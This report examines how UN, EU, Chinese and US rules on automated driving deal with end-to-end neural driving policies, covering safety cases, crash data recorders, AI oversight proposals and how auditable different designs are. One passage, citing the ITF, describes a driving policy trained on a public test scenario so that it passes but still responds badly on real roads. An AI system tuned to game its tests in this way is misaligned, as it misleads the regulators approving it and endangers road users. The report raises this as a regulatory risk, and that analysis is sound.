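The demonstration takes the form of a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this with a single performance metric. Similarly, a representative of Japan who co-chaired the drafting group told the Forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs is a website that tracks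 and summarises UN documents on vehicle regulation.

Unlike the cut-in formula, this approach relies on judgment. A test engineer can settle in an afternoon whether a car hit the van, but an assessor who reads a safety case has to decide whether its argument is convincing. Readable parts may help with that, though no rule requires them. The assessor could have wide discretion. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for how to assess them.

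A guidance document is meant to make the judgments more uniform. The Forum received it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The guidance covers what evidence manufacturers should provide for the requirements and how to structure a safety case. One proposed passage describes the competent and careful human driver as a "technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea.

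Physical quantities matter again once the car is on the road. The European Commission has presented research on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that might reveal a problem before people get hurt. The researchers used a US collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They measured how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TTC scored 0.832, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about five times in six. The plain distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. These scores support monitoring more than one quantity. They are consistent with the poor results for TTC in the study by Cheng and colleagues, because crashes are easier to tell from normal driving than from near misses.

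China has written its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Chinese representative said the national rules build on the draft UN text with more detailed provisions. The United States is instead updating voluntary guidance, and one of the proposed chapters covers the safety case.

### What a car must record around a crash

Ordinary event data recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, point out that a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not trigger the airbags. Chen and Hynd work at TRL, a UK transport consultancy that advised the British government on the UN recorder for automated vehicles, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. This system stores time-stamped flags for events such as a collision, an emergency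 manoeuvre or a severe system failure. A triggering event also starts a more detailed recording.

The global regulation requires that recording to include camera images from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In the Tempe crash, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so this window would have covered the whole period from detection to impact.

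The recorder's most important purpose is to establish whether a person or the automated driving system (ADS) was driving. Chen and Hynd note that if the ADS was in control, the manufacturer or the company that holds the authorisation is liable, and the person in the car is not. They describe the detailed data as answering "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", which leaves out why the policy produced that response.

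EU Regulation 2022/1426 comes closer, because it requires the record of each event to include the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". The reason is easy to record if the car stops because a sensor has failed or because it has reached the edge of its permitted area. If an end-to-end policy starts emergency braking, its maker could enter "collision risk", which would be true but give an investigator almost no information. The time stamps may also be wrong by up to one second either way, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m in that time. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the record to show the order of events that share a time stamp.

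Suppose a car runs into an unlit trailer. The record shows that the system was driving, that it never began an emergency manoeuvre, and that a faint outline of the trailer was visible in the images for four seconds. To find out whether the system missed the trailer or detected it and drove on, an investigator needs data from inside the software. If the system is a modular stack and its maker kept the object list, the list may contain the answer. For an end-to-end policy, the investigator would have to rerun the network.

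An exact replay takes more than fourteen seconds of video. The investigator needs footage from every camera the policy used, at the quality it received, and possibly information it had stored from before the recording window began. The investigator also needs the exact version of the network. The EU rules help with this by requiring each recorded event to be traceable to the software version that was running. A regulator who wanted to make end-to-end policies easier to investigate could start by requiring manufacturers to keep enough data for an exact replay. This would also be useful for modular stacks, and it wouldn't dictate how manufacturers design their planners.

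### Regulators who want to look at AI itself

Regulators have argued for years about whether AI needs its own rules. In one UN discussion reported by GlobalAutoRegs, a Russian expert proposed treating AI as software, and therefore as a design feature that should not be subject to design requirements. He also thought it impossible to verify how AI systems perform. In 2022, a French expert called transparency the basis for trust and stressed that authorities must be able to check that such systems work, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

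The UN now has a working group on AI in vehicles. According to the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the group was needed because manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". The group's task was to review existing standards and research and to write guidance on good practice.

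In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the group that manufacturers run an AI management system covering data, training, testing, changes and monitoring. An authority would examine how a company develops its networks and wouldn't need special tests for each network. The proposal is meant to fit any technology, and a policy's inputs play no special part in it.

The Dutch proposal would also let manufacturers update a model without getting a new approval each time. Another UN paper on AI in vehicle safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is stricter. It treats a retrained network as a new version of the system, which needs fresh validation and assessment before the manufacturer sends it to cars. The two might be compatible if the manufacturer does the reassessment under a process that the authority has already audited. It is harder to decide how much an authority should leave to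 the manufacturer when the policy is end-to-end, because retraining it to handle roundabouts may change how it behaves at traffic lights.

In October 2026, Japan addressed end-to-end systems directly in a paper to the group drafting the new UN rules. Japan acknowledged that these systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but worried that people can't see how they decide, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, which the existing texts evidently lack, and only then consider amendments.

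Any amendment will take time, as the group's second phase starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and its final drafts are due by January 2029. The group's terms of reference require proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral", which would make it difficult to demand engineered inputs. But a requirement that investigators can reproduce a decision could apply to every design.

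The EU AI Act of 2024 leaves cars largely to vehicle regulators. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. But it lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of its first annex, and these requirements don't apply directly to systems covered by that section. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle laws. So if the EU ever requires readable decisions from automated cars, it will probably do so through a successor to Regulation 2022/1426. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, has since entered into force, according to a headline on the page of ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

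### Whether neutral rules are neutral in practice

Khastgir (2026), who heads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomes the UN rules as technology neutral in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*. There is a good case for this approach. If regulators had required planners to take TTC as an input, they would have built its limitations into every car, and a manufacturer with a better measure would have had to wait for an amendment. A planner can also receive a required input but rely on the camera images instead, so the car would comply without becoming easier to audit. Finally, the public benefits more from fewer crashes than from crashes that are easier to explain.

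The same rules can still require more work for one design than for another. The table compares the work that would support typical parts of a safety case.

| What the manufacturer has to show | Modular stack with defined interfaces | End-to-end policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each hazard leads to tested requirements | Separate requirements for perception and planning | Requirements for the planned path only |
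| The effects of a fault are understood | Engineers follow a wrong value from one module to the next | Engineers inject faults and observe the path |
| An update hasn't made the car less safe | Retest the changed module, then the whole car | Retest the whole car |
| The cause of a crash is known | Find the first wrong value in the log | Replay, probes and edited scenes |

These advantages come from the interfaces between modules, regardless of the type of planner. With DriveRL, for example, a developer could write a requirement for the object list but couldn't trace it through the network that uses the list. If the planner were a readable decision tree, the developer could do both. Training the modules jointly also weakens these advantages, because the values passed between them may stop matching their labels.

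Defenders of end-to-end learning can answer that separate requirements may give false comfort, because perception and planning can each pass their own tests and still fail together. Uber's software failed this way when a change of label erased a pedestrian's tracking history. Every manufacturer has to test the whole car anyway, so the extra work for an end-to-end policy is mainly in the amount of testing after each update and in investigating failures. That may be a lot of work, but a company with good simulators and a big fleet could well accept it.

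The ITF warns that if authorities test only behaviour, manufacturers may fit their systems to scenarios they know in advance, and it wants authorities to keep changing and randomising the tests. The cut-in formula is public, so a company could train a policy on millions of cut-ins just above the threshold. The policy would pass but might still respond badly when a motorcycle cuts in. Engineers could also tune a rule-based planner to the test, but an assessor would be more likely to find the special treatment by reading the planner's rules.

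The UK has examined whether a driving system could receive its own approval, separate from the car, as tyres and lamps do. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers. The UK's paper lists difficulties that include splitting the requirements, unclear legal responsibility and the possibility that companies withhold information. An end-to-end policy may suit such an approval because its interface is simple, with sensor data going in and a path coming out. But a carmaker who buys one can't inspect its decisions from outside, and would depend on the supplier after a crash.

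### Approvals for end-to-end systems

No car can hold an approval under Regulation 185 until the regulation takes effect. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the UN official François Guichard told AFP a few manufacturers "are already in the starting blocks". There seems to be no public case yet of an authority approving a purely end-to-end policy to drive without supervision and publishing the evidence it relied on.

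In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and don't need federal approval before sale. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin therefore doesn't show that a federal regulator examined the network and found it acceptable.

An end-to-end network can reach the road sooner as a driver assistance system. The UN rules for driver control assistance systems, as published by EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver. They accept that a system may not follow every traffic rule in every country, because the driver's continued involvement is "deemed to compensate for this". Approval therefore depends partly on the driver watching the road and stepping in. The rules also warn that drivers may rely on the system too much, and link that risk to how good the system is.

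A manufacturer that wants to remove the driver has to replace that part of the argument. One option is to add a separate safety stack, which allows the requirements to be split under ISO 26262 but brings back an object list and its omissions. Another is to rely on a driving record long enough to support the claim without explaining how the policy decides, though an authority would have to decide how much of that record still counts after each retraining.
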